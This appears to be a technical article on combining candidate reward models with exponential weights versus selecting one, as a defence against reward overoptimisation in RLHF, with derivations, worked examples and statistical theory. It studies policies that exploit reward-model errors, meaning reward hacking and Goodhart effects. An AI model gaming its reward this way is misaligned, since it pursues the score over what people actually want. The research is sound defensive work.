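# Averaging reward models with exponential weights versus picking the best-fitting one, as protection against reward overoptimisation

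## Reward models, overoptimisation and the choice among candidates

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers train one on human judgements, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the responses. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to train a language model on tasks where no program can check the answer.

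The first stage usually leaves a developer with more than one reward model. Different random seeds, base models and training settings give slightly different functions, and several will often fit the human judgements about equally well. The developer can select the one that fits best, or average them all with weights that fall exponentially as the fit worsens. Either way, training then pushes the policy to maximise the resulting score, which tends to lead it to outputs where the score is wrong.

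### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses rather than from individual scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes a typical dataset. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields one comparison per pair of responses, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Comparisons from the same ranking were also so strongly correlated that when the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. The number of comparisons therefore overstates how much independent evidence a developer has.

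To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which response a beats response b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training then minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the labeller preferred, averaged over all n comparisons. A model that always assigns 50% has a loss of 0.69. If a model gives the preferred response only 5%, the loss for that comparison is 3.0, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Below, "fit" means this average loss.

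Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes when it is applied to text. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. They also point out that reward modelling has far fewer comparisons to work with than a public arena that ranks chatbots by the same formula. In the arena, 130 models had played more than 26,000 matches each on average, whereas a response in reward modelling typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to predict the score from features of the text, and its score for an unusual response is an extrapolation.

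The formula depends only on differences in reward, so the comparisons leave a constant for each prompt undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding such a constant to a reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. The same holds for a weighted average of the candidates, because their constants average to another constant for each prompt. But the constants can change the preferences and optimal policy that result from taking the minimum or median. Before such combinations made sense, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to add a term to the training loss that pulls the rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

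### Optimising a policy against the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-K, which draws K responses from the policy, scores them and returns the top one, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from a bidder who overestimated the item's value. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the resulting distribution of responses differs from the starting policy's. The usual formula for best-of-K is log K − (K − 1)/K, which gives 1.8 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) at K = 16 and 5.9 at K = 1,000. The divergence therefore grows slowly, while the computation needed for sampling grows in proportion to K.

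Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead, usually by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes many small updates. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the KL coefficient, the price of moving away from it. (This β is unrelated to the temperature T of exponential weights, although both sit in the denominator of an exponent.) The solution has a closed form:

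π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* back in shows why. For a single prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*); the first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π = π*. For a language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, so PPO only approximates this policy.

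If the reward model overrates one response by δ, the error multiplies that response's odds against the others under the optimal policy by exp(δ/β). Because this factor is exponential, small errors can have large effects. With β = 0.02, an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 148.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that makes the effect visible. The starting policy gives two ordinary responses a probability of 0.49 each and a third, odd one 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some spurious feature. Suppose only the odd response has that feature, at full strength; the rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On ordinary samples this reward looks fine, since it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third hardly ever turns up. Now optimise:

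| | Mean reward | Mean true quality | Probability of the odd response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| β = 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

Mild optimisation improves the true quality of responses because it mostly moves probability from the second response to the first. Under strong optimisation, true quality ends well below its starting point while the reward model's score keeps rising.

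### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward experiment

This rise and fall is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

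With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the change in gold score followed two curves:

- best-of-K: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The first is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K form from data up to K = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to K = 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-K to produce the same improvement and the same damage, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

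Larger proxies did better. The harmful coefficient b shrank smoothly as proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, while in reinforcement learning the same value of a fitted every size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the effect did not follow a clean formula. Penalising KL did not improve the gold score available at a given distance. It only made the policy stop sooner, like ending the training early. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

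To explain why the gold score falls, rather than just rising more slowly than the proxy, Gao and colleagues considered four kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished in 2018. The regressional kind comes from noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise, each unit of proxy reward brings only Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) units of quality, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy but does not fall. In the causal kind, the reward model picks up a feature, such as length, that accompanies quality without producing it. The extremal kind appears when optimisation leaves the region the training data covered. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the data but stop being better at lengths beyond it. The adversarial kind requires a policy that manipulates the proxy, which they thought their models were too weak to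 do. They attributed most of the decline to the extremal kind. This matters for averaging because averaging over candidates reduces independent noise but does not remove a mistaken extrapolation that every candidate has learned.

The experiment used labels without noise, unlike those of real annotators, and could not detect a gap between gold reward and human intent. Despite these limits, the basic finding has held up. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, still found a little overoptimisation after four rounds of fresh labels and retraining. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It also appears when the reward comes from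 a written rubric. In a medical task in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula for how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues lacked. Using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain therefore means raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power. Developers cannot easily improve robustness by adding labels, which is part of the appeal of making better use of the candidate reward models they already have.

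However, some rewards can be optimised without true quality falling. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, as optimisation increases with methods such as best-of-K, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start.

### Where candidates come from

The easiest way to produce candidates is to vary the random seed. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings, differing only in the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models trained for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, differed in learning rate, number of passes over the data,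 base model and preference dataset. Candidates can also be trained on separate subsets of the comparisons, but Coste and colleagues decided against this because less data makes each model worse.

Such candidates can be very hard to tell apart on the data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 models of the smallest size on a summarisation task. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On 1,000 held-out comparisons, the sampling error of a single accuracy figure would be about 1.5 points, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring model would be choosing largely by luck.

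The reward models disagree more on responses unlike those in the data. When two of the models with different pretraining seeds ranked the same 16 responses, they gave their top score to different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of them lowered the agreement further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that scores varied widely across ten reward models trained from the same base model on the same data. The score differences between preferred and rejected responses also varied widely, so constant offsets between the models can't explain the variation. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The comparisons determine the reward on responses like those in the data but constrain it only loosely elsewhere, where it depends on chance differences in initialisation and pretraining.

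### Predicting preferences and surviving optimisation

The best candidate and the average can be compared on how well they predict new preferences, or on how good a policy they leave after optimisation. If good prediction guaranteed robustness, both comparisons would favour the same choice. Gao and colleagues made a similar hypothesis, that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. They found weak evidence for it among models of one family trained in one way.

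The hypothesis does badly when the candidates are more varied. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy against each of two reward models with nearly the same accuracy. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% on three benchmarks, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Both reward models write out reasons before their verdicts, and RRM-32B had more often reached the correct verdict for a bad reason, such as the presence of bullet points.

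*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed data at every size, but the judges that answered at once trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and a follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive, so the results don't establish the effect of reasoning itself. They are still fairly direct evidence that a lower error on fixed comparisons need not lead to a better policy.

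How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's performance seems to depend on the optimiser. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16, which stays close to the starting policy. In PPO runs with 17 of them, every reasonably good reward model led to about the same result, except that performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, but some errors are harmless to a policy in training and a few help it. Log loss also ignores how errors affect the policy. It averages over the pairs in the data, while a policy under strong optimisation produces responses that were rare or absent there. A theorem that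 bounds the log loss of an average, or of the selected candidate, therefore covers only prediction, and a case for averaging as protection also needs an argument about those responses.

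## How exponential weights combine reward models

Exponential weighting takes a set of finished reward models and gives each a share of the final score according to how well it predicts preferences. It needs no retraining. With M candidates, whose rewards are r₁ to r_M, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Put the scores of all the candidates on one scale.
2. Take n comparisons that played no part in training the candidates, and compute the average log loss L_j of each candidate on them.
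3. Pick a prior π_j (usually 1/M for every candidate) and a temperature T, and compute the weights w_j = π_j exp(−n L_j / T) / Σ_k π_k exp(−n L_k / T).
4. Score a response y to a prompt x as r̄(x, y) = Σ_j w_j r_j(x, y), and optimise the policy against r̄.

The denominator in step 3 only makes the weights sum to one. The developer computes the M weights once and uses them for every prompt and response. A candidate that predicts ordinary preferences well therefore keeps its large weight even on an unusual response that it overrates. Each score requires M model evaluations instead of one, although the developer can drop candidates with negligible weight.

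### Deriving the weights

The formula is the solution to a small optimisation problem, which Rigollet and Tsybakov (2012), in *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting*, set out for squared error. The loss of a weighted average of predictions is never larger than the weighted average of the individual losses. Log loss has the same property, because it is a convex function of the reward gap. One way to get a good average is therefore to look for weights λ that make Σ λ_j L_j small. On its own this leads straight back to selection, since a weighted average of M numbers is smallest when all the weight sits on the smallest number. Rigollet and Tsybakov add a penalty for moving away from the prior and minimise

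Σ_j λ_j L_j + (T/n) KL(λ ‖ π), where KL(λ ‖ π) = Σ_j λ_j log(λ_j / π_j).

Let Z be the denominator in step 3. Substituting the weights w into the objective turns it into

(T/n) KL(λ ‖ w) − (T/n) log Z.

The second term does not depend on λ, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only at λ = w. This is the same calculation that gave the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the prior in place of the starting policy, −L_j in place of the reward and T/n in place of β.

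The ratio of two weights shows what the temperature does:

w_i / w_j = (π_i / π_j) exp(n (L_j − L_i) / T).

As T approaches zero, any lead in fit makes this ratio grow without limit, so the best-fitting candidate gets all the weight. As T approaches infinity, the exponent goes to zero and the weights approach the prior. Dalalyan and Salmon (2012), in *Sharp Oracle Inequalities for Aggregation of Affine Estimators*, interpret the temperature as confidence in the measured fit. Since n and T enter only through n/T, T = 4 with 2,000 comparisons gives the same weights as T = 1 with 500 comparisons if the average losses are equal.

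At T = 1, w_j is the posterior probability of candidate j, provided that the comparisons are independent and one of the candidates is true. This is because exp(−n L_j) is the probability that candidate j assigned to the labellers' actual choices. *Aggregation by Exponential Weighting, Sharp PAC-Bayesian Bounds and Sparsity* (Dalalyan and Tsybakov, 2008) gives the equivalent for squared error, where the average is the posterior mean in a "phantom" model with Gaussian noise of variance T/2. The paper's results don't require the phantom model to be true, and they also cover other kinds of noise.

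Each candidate's weight depends on its own loss relative to the others', so a mediocre candidate gets no extra weight if its errors happen to cancel those of the rest. The weights therefore do not minimise the loss of the average itself. Near-duplicates cause a related problem. If four of five candidates are near-copies of one another and all five fit equally well, a uniform prior gives the copies 80% of the total weight. A prior split evenly between the group of copies and the fifth candidate gives the copies 50%, which seems more sensible when, say, several candidates share a pretrained model. However, the prior has little influence once the data separate the candidates. With 2,000 comparisons and T = 1, a tenfold advantage in the prior offsets a loss gap of only about 0.0012.

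The method is much older than reward models, and Dalalyan and Tsybakov date the idea to the 1970s. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992), whose first versions appeared in 1989, describes an algorithm that predicts by a weighted vote over a pool of predictors. One variant multiplies a predictor's weight by a fixed factor each time it errs. With a factor of 1/2, a predictor with m mistakes has weight 2^(−m). This is an exponential weight whose total loss is the number of mistakes, with T = 1/log 2, or about 1.44. Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalised both this algorithm and Bayes' rule. Catoni and Yang independently developed the statistical theory around 2000, and in 2006 Leung and Barron extended it to certain simple estimators fitted on the same data that set the weights. The terms "temperature" and "Gibbs posterior" come from an analogy with thermodynamics,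 which Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel credit to Catoni in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation* (2026).

### Three models that fit almost equally well

Suppose three candidates have average log losses of 0.600, 0.602 and 0.610, and the prior is uniform. The weights are then:

| | Loss 0.600 | Loss 0.602 | Loss 0.610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
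| 2,000 comparisons, T = 4 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 comparisons, T = 20 | 0.457 | 0.374 | 0.168 |
| 200 comparisons, T = 1 | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 |

The first two models fit almost equally well per comparison. The geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the preferred response is 54.9% for the first and 54.8% for the second. But the formula uses total loss, so over 2,000 comparisons a gap of 0.002 per comparison adds up to 4. At T = 1, that gives odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the first model. With 200 comparisons, the total gap is only 0.4 and the odds are 1.5 to 1.

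With T fixed, more data therefore turns averaging into selection. If the gap stays at 0.002, the first model reaches odds of 99 to 1 over the second after about 2,300 comparisons at T = 1 and 46,000 at T = 20. Averaging continues only among models whose measured losses tie or differ by no more than about T/n.

Even equally good models often don't produce such ties. Suppose the difference between two models' losses on a single comparison has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 2,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0022, so the 0.002 lead in the table could easily be luck, yet at T = 1 it gives the leading model 98% of the weight. If the two models have the same expected loss, the difference in their total losses is a random walk, with a standard deviation of 4.5 after 2,000 comparisons and 45 after 200,000. At T = 1, one of them will probably end up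 with nearly all the weight by chance. The weight reliably stays spread only across models that make nearly the same predictions, and averaging those changes little. A developer who wants to average over models that differ needs a higher temperature, and how much higher depends on the noise in the labels.

Simpler weighting schemes behave differently from exponential weights. *BaseReward* (2025), a project on reward models for images and text, tested a plain average, weights based on each model's validation accuracy, and weights based on its average confidence margin. If weights are proportional to accuracy, three models with accuracies of 65.5%, 65.8% and 66.1% get weights of 0.332, 0.333 and 0.335. The result is almost the same as a plain average, however many comparisons the accuracies are based on.

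### Putting the scores on one scale

The undetermined constant in each candidate's scores for a prompt is harmless in a weighted average, but it matters if the developer transforms the scores non-linearly before averaging. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace a reward r with log σ(r), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that further improvements to an already good response count for less. Applying this to raw scores would make a candidate's influence depend on the arbitrary constant. For example, if two responses have rewards that differ by 1, their transformed scores differ by 0.004 when the constant places them at 5 and 6, but by 0.99 when it places them at −5 and −4.

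Wang and colleagues avoided this by first subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal, and for helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of rewards, estimated from 64 sampled responses. They were combining rewards for different goals, but the same subtraction would work for several candidate reward models that measure the same thing.

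Scale, however, matters because multiplying a reward by a constant changes its predicted preferences. Suppose one candidate scores response a higher than b by 1, and another scores b higher than a by 0.5. With equal weights, the average favours a by 0.25. If the second candidate's scores were ten times larger, the average would favour b by 2, although neither candidate's ranking had changed. Candidates trained on comparisons with the log loss share a unit, the log-odds of being preferred, but overfitting can inflate their scores. Candidates trained in other ways, such as to reproduce ratings from 1 to 5, need not use that unit.

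A wrong unit also distorts the weights. A candidate that ranks every pair correctly but with gaps of 0.01 has a log loss of 0.69, hardly better than a coin toss. The developer can correct this by multiplying each candidate's scores by a positive constant that minimises its log loss on held-out comparisons. The developer should then calculate the weights from the losses of the rescaled scores, since those are the scores being averaged.

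Work on training with several different rewards often standardises scores instead, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) does this separately for each reward, within a group of responses to the same prompt, before summing them. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that these scores are fragile when rewards are binary, tied, skewed or prone to outliers, and replaces them with a quantile-based version. Standardising also removes information about how far apart a candidate reward model's scores were. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 become identical to scores of 0, 1 and 2, so a candidate that gives three responses almost the same score counts as much as one that gives them very different scores. Fitting a single multiplier per candidate keeps that information.

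### Why the comparisons must be held out

The losses in the formula are meant to estimate how well each candidate would predict new preferences. Training losses are poor estimates of this, because a model can lower them by memorising labels, including noisy ones. Suppose one candidate has memorised many labels and has a loss of 0.45 in training and 0.65 on new comparisons, while another has memorised fewer and has losses of 0.58 and 0.60. With 2,000 training comparisons at T = 1, the formula would give the worse model e²⁶⁰ times as much weight as the better one. A temperature of 20 only reduces this ratio to e¹³, or about 440,000. Picking the model with the lowest training loss would also favour the worse one, so averaging offers no protection against this error at ordinary temperatures.

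The theory mostly avoids the problem of reusing data by assuming that the candidates were fitted on a different sample from the one that sets the weights. Dalalyan and Tsybakov call such candidates "frozen". Rigollet and Tsybakov note that using the same data for both steps would clearly lead to overfitting for estimators in general, although it works for some special types.

The main exception is the family that Dalalyan and Salmon study, in which every fitted value is a linear function of the observed data plus a constant. For these, one can calculate how much overfitting lowers each candidate's training error. If A is the matrix that turns n observations into n fitted values and the noise has variance σ², an unbiased estimate of the risk is the training error plus 2σ² trace(A)/n, minus σ². The trace adds up how strongly each fitted value depends on its own observation, so candidates that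 follow individual data points closely get a larger penalty. A neural reward model is not a linear function of its labels, so this correction does not apply to it.

The developer therefore has to hold some comparisons out of training. They should split the data by prompt, because a random split would put correlated comparisons from the same ranking into both sets. Using the held-out set to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep also makes the losses on it somewhat too low. Fitting one multiplier per candidate on the held-out set is a milder form of reuse and probably harmless with thousands of comparisons.

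### Averaging rewards, probabilities or parameters

Once the weights are fixed, a developer could average several quantities. Step 4 averages the rewards. The result is a reward function, so it can be used in the Bradley–Terry formula, and its log-odds for any pair are the weighted average of the candidates' log-odds.

One could instead average the candidates' predicted probabilities for each pair. At T = 1, this gives the Bayesian prediction for the next label. The two methods nearly agree when the reward gaps are small, because the logistic function is almost straight around zero, but they can differ a lot when one candidate's gap is extreme. Suppose two of three equally weighted candidates score a response 1 below the alternative and the third scores it 10 above. Averaging the rewards gives the response a 94% chance of being preferred, while averaging the probabilities gives it 51%. Averaging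 probabilities limits how much a single candidate can contribute, because a probability cannot exceed one, whereas rewards are unbounded.

Averaged probabilities have a defect of their own: they may not correspond to any reward function. Let three models with equal weights score the responses a, b and c as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
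| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In two of the models, a scores 1 higher than b, so the probability that a beats b is 0.731. In the other, a scores 2 lower, so the probability is 0.119. The average is 0.527. The same calculation gives 0.527 for b over c and for c over a. The averaged preferences therefore form a cycle, which no assignment of scores can reproduce, whereas averaging the rewards gives all three responses the same score.

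This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory, with models in place of voters. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward function can match every pairwise preference, leaving exact ties aside, if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle. They also show that if at least three labellers rank the responses at random, the probability of a cycle in their majority preferences approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Reward models trained on the same data agree far more than random rankings, so cycles among them should be rarer.

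Matching the exact probabilities is stricter than matching only their direction. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a Bradley–Terry reward can match them exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. Here each is 0.109 and they sum to 0.326, so the condition fails. An equivalent test is the product rule described in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), which requires a cycle and its reverse to be equally probable. In the example, the cycle has probability 0.527³ = 0.146 and its reverse has probability 0.473³ = 0.106.

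Best-of-K and PPO both need a score for each response, so a developer who averages probabilities has to turn them back into scores. One obvious way is to score each response by its average probability of beating a fixed reference response. In the example, the ranking then depends on the reference. The order is c, a, b when the reference is a, and a, b, c when it is b. Averaging rewards gives each response a score without the need to choose a reference.

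A third possibility is to draw one candidate at random, with the weights as probabilities. Littlestone and Warmuth analysed a randomised version of their algorithm that works like this. The expected loss of a random draw is the weighted average of the candidates' losses, which is 0.602 on the held-out comparisons in the three-model example at T = 20. The averaged reward's loss is never higher than this average, and it is further below it the more the candidates' reward gaps differ.

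In reinforcement learning, drawing a new reward model for every response gives the same expected reward as averaging the models, but adds noise. Part of this noise comes from the arbitrary constants in the models' scores, since two responses to one prompt may be scored by different models. The constants would affect best-of-K more, because responses scored by the model with the largest constant would tend to win. Drawing one model per prompt solves this problem. If a single model is drawn for the whole training run, the method amounts to selecting one model partly by chance, and the policy can exploit every error in that model.

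Finally, one can average the networks' parameters and run the single resulting network. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) does this with equal weights, but exponential weights could be used just as easily. Scoring a response then takes one model evaluation however many candidates are averaged, whereas the memory and computation needed to average rewards grow in proportion to M. But a neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, so the merged network's reward is generally not the average of the candidates' rewards, and its loss is no longer guaranteed to be at most their weighted average loss.

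Ramé and colleagues observed that when two reward models start from the same pretrained model, a network whose parameters are a weighted average of theirs is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. To get candidates that differed enough to be worth averaging, they varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and started from different checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run. The property fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random initial values. Parameter averaging is therefore unsuitable for candidates from different pretraining runs, like those that Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained separately, but their rewards can still be averaged if they are on a common scale.

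## What is proved about averaging and about selecting one model

Statisticians have compared selection with exponential weights mostly for squared loss, and that comparison is now nearly complete. Selection can be less accurate than it needs to be when candidates nearly tie. Exponential weights at a suitable temperature avoid this loss of accuracy on average over the datasets a developer might have drawn, but not for each dataset. Two less familiar weighting methods avoid it for nearly all datasets.

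### Matching the best candidate

The theory starts from M fixed functions f₁ to f_M, each of which predicts a number Y from an input X, and n independent observations that played no part in fitting them. The risk R(f) is the expected squared error of f on a new observation. Nobody knows which candidate has the lowest risk, and the aim is to do nearly as well as that candidate anyway. A typical theorem has the form

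E[R(f̂)] ≤ C · min_j R(f_j) + remainder,

where f̂ is the function the method returns and the expectation runs over possible datasets. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because it compares the method with an imaginary oracle who knows the best candidate. When C = 1 the inequality is "sharp", and the remainder bounds the excess risk. A slightly larger C is worse than it looks: if the best candidate has a risk of 0.2, C = 1.1 allows an extra 0.02 however much data there is. None of the candidates has to be true, as Rigollet and Tsybakov emphasise, since the benchmark is only the best of those available.

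Some theorems assume a fixed design, where the inputs are given in advance and risk measures error at those inputs. Others assume a random design, where risk measures error at new inputs from the same distribution. Random design is closer to reward modelling, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, but a policy under optimisation soon leaves that distribution. Preference labels are binary and developers usually fit them with log loss, which affects the temperature the theory requires.

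### The cost of selection in the worst case

For fixed design with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², Rigollet and Tsybakov show that picking the best-fitting candidate has an expected excess risk of at most 4σ√(2 log M / n). They also construct a set of candidates for which every selector, including those that penalise complexity, has an expected excess risk of at least a constant times σ√(log M / n) for some true function, so no selector can improve on this rate.

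For exponential weights with T ≥ 4σ², the expected risk is at most

min over λ of Σ λ_j R(f_j) + (T/n) KL(λ ‖ π).

This is the objective that defines the weights, with true risks in place of measured losses. With a uniform prior, putting all of λ on the best candidate gives a remainder of T log M / n. If k candidates tie for best, spreading λ evenly over them lowers the remainder to T log(M/k) / n. With another prior π, putting all of λ on candidate j gives a remainder of T log(1/π_j) / n, which is the starting point for sparsity bounds.

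For M = 8, n = 2,000 and σ = 1, the rate is about 0.032 for selection and 0.001 for the average, ignoring constants. Selection would need about 1.9 million observations to match the average's rate. No method can achieve a worst-case rate better than order log M / n, so the average is optimal up to a constant.

The theorem's worst case changes with n, because for each sample size it allows a new set of candidates that are hard to tell apart with that much data. On any one problem, selection eventually does very well. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) proves that for values in [0, 1] the probability of selecting a candidate that is not the best is at most M exp(−nΔ²/8), where Δ is the gap in risk between the best candidates and the next one. With eight candidates and a gap of 0.1, 10,000 observations bring this bound down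 to 0.003%. With a gap of 0.01, it takes about 406,000 observations to bring it down to 5%.

So selection has a problem when the gap is small compared with about 1/√n. Candidate reward models can easily be that close, as the summarisation models of Eisenstein and colleagues were. But a developer who selects the wrong one of two nearly tied models loses only the small gap between them, so these theorems are about small differences in prediction error.

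### Why an average gains from disagreement

It isn't obvious that averaging should help with near-ties, because an average also puts weight on the worse candidate. It helps because squared loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Høgsgaard and colleagues write the gain as an exact identity. For any weights w, with f̄ for the weighted average,

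R(f̄) = Σ w_j R(f_j) − E[Σ w_j (f_j(X) − f̄(X))²].

The sum is the expected risk of drawing one candidate at random with probabilities w. Averaging the candidates' predictions reduces this risk by the variance of those predictions.

Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, use a two-candidate example that shows both the gain from averaging and its limits. In a version of this example, the correct answer is always 0. Candidate A predicts 1 on 49.5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and candidate B does the opposite. Their risks are 0.495 and 0.505. An equal average predicts 0.5 everywhere and has a risk of 0.25, about half that of either candidate.

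Now suppose a developer has 2,501 observations (an odd number, so that the candidates cannot tie). The difference between the candidates' total losses has a mean of 25 in A's favour and a standard deviation of 50. A normal approximation gives the following:

| | Chance of doing worse than A | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 31% | +0.003 |
| T = 0.1 | 31% | +0.003 |
| T = 1 | 28% | −0.004 |
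| T = 4 | 19% | −0.025 |
| T = 20 | 1% | −0.12 |
| Equal weights | 0% | −0.245 |

At T = 0.1 the average is almost identical to selection, since even a lead of one in total loss gives the leader odds of e¹⁰ to 1. At T = 4 it still resembles selection in most datasets, but in about one in six both candidates keep more than 5% of the weight. The gains in those datasets outweigh the losses in the datasets where B leads clearly, so the expected excess risk is negative, which no selector can achieve. But the developer still has a 19% chance of ending up with a worse predictor than A.

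The example overstates the benefit of averaging because the two candidates disagree completely on every input. The gain shrinks when they disagree less. The example also makes high temperatures look safe, but they are unsafe when many of the candidates are poor.

### Where exponential weights fail

Lecué and Mendelson prove two lower bounds for exponential weights in random design, both with only two candidates. When T is below some small constant, the expected excess risk is at least of order 1/√n, as it is for selection. For any T up to a constant times √n / log n, the excess risk is at least of order 1/√n with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. Other methods achieve order 1/n in the same setting.

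The example above behaves this way when the gap shrinks as the data grow. With 250,001 observations and a gap of 0.001, the chance of doing worse than the better candidate is 29% at T = 4 and still 22% at T = 20. In most of the datasets where this happens, the excess risk is close to 0.001, which is tiny but about 90 times T log M / n at T = 4.

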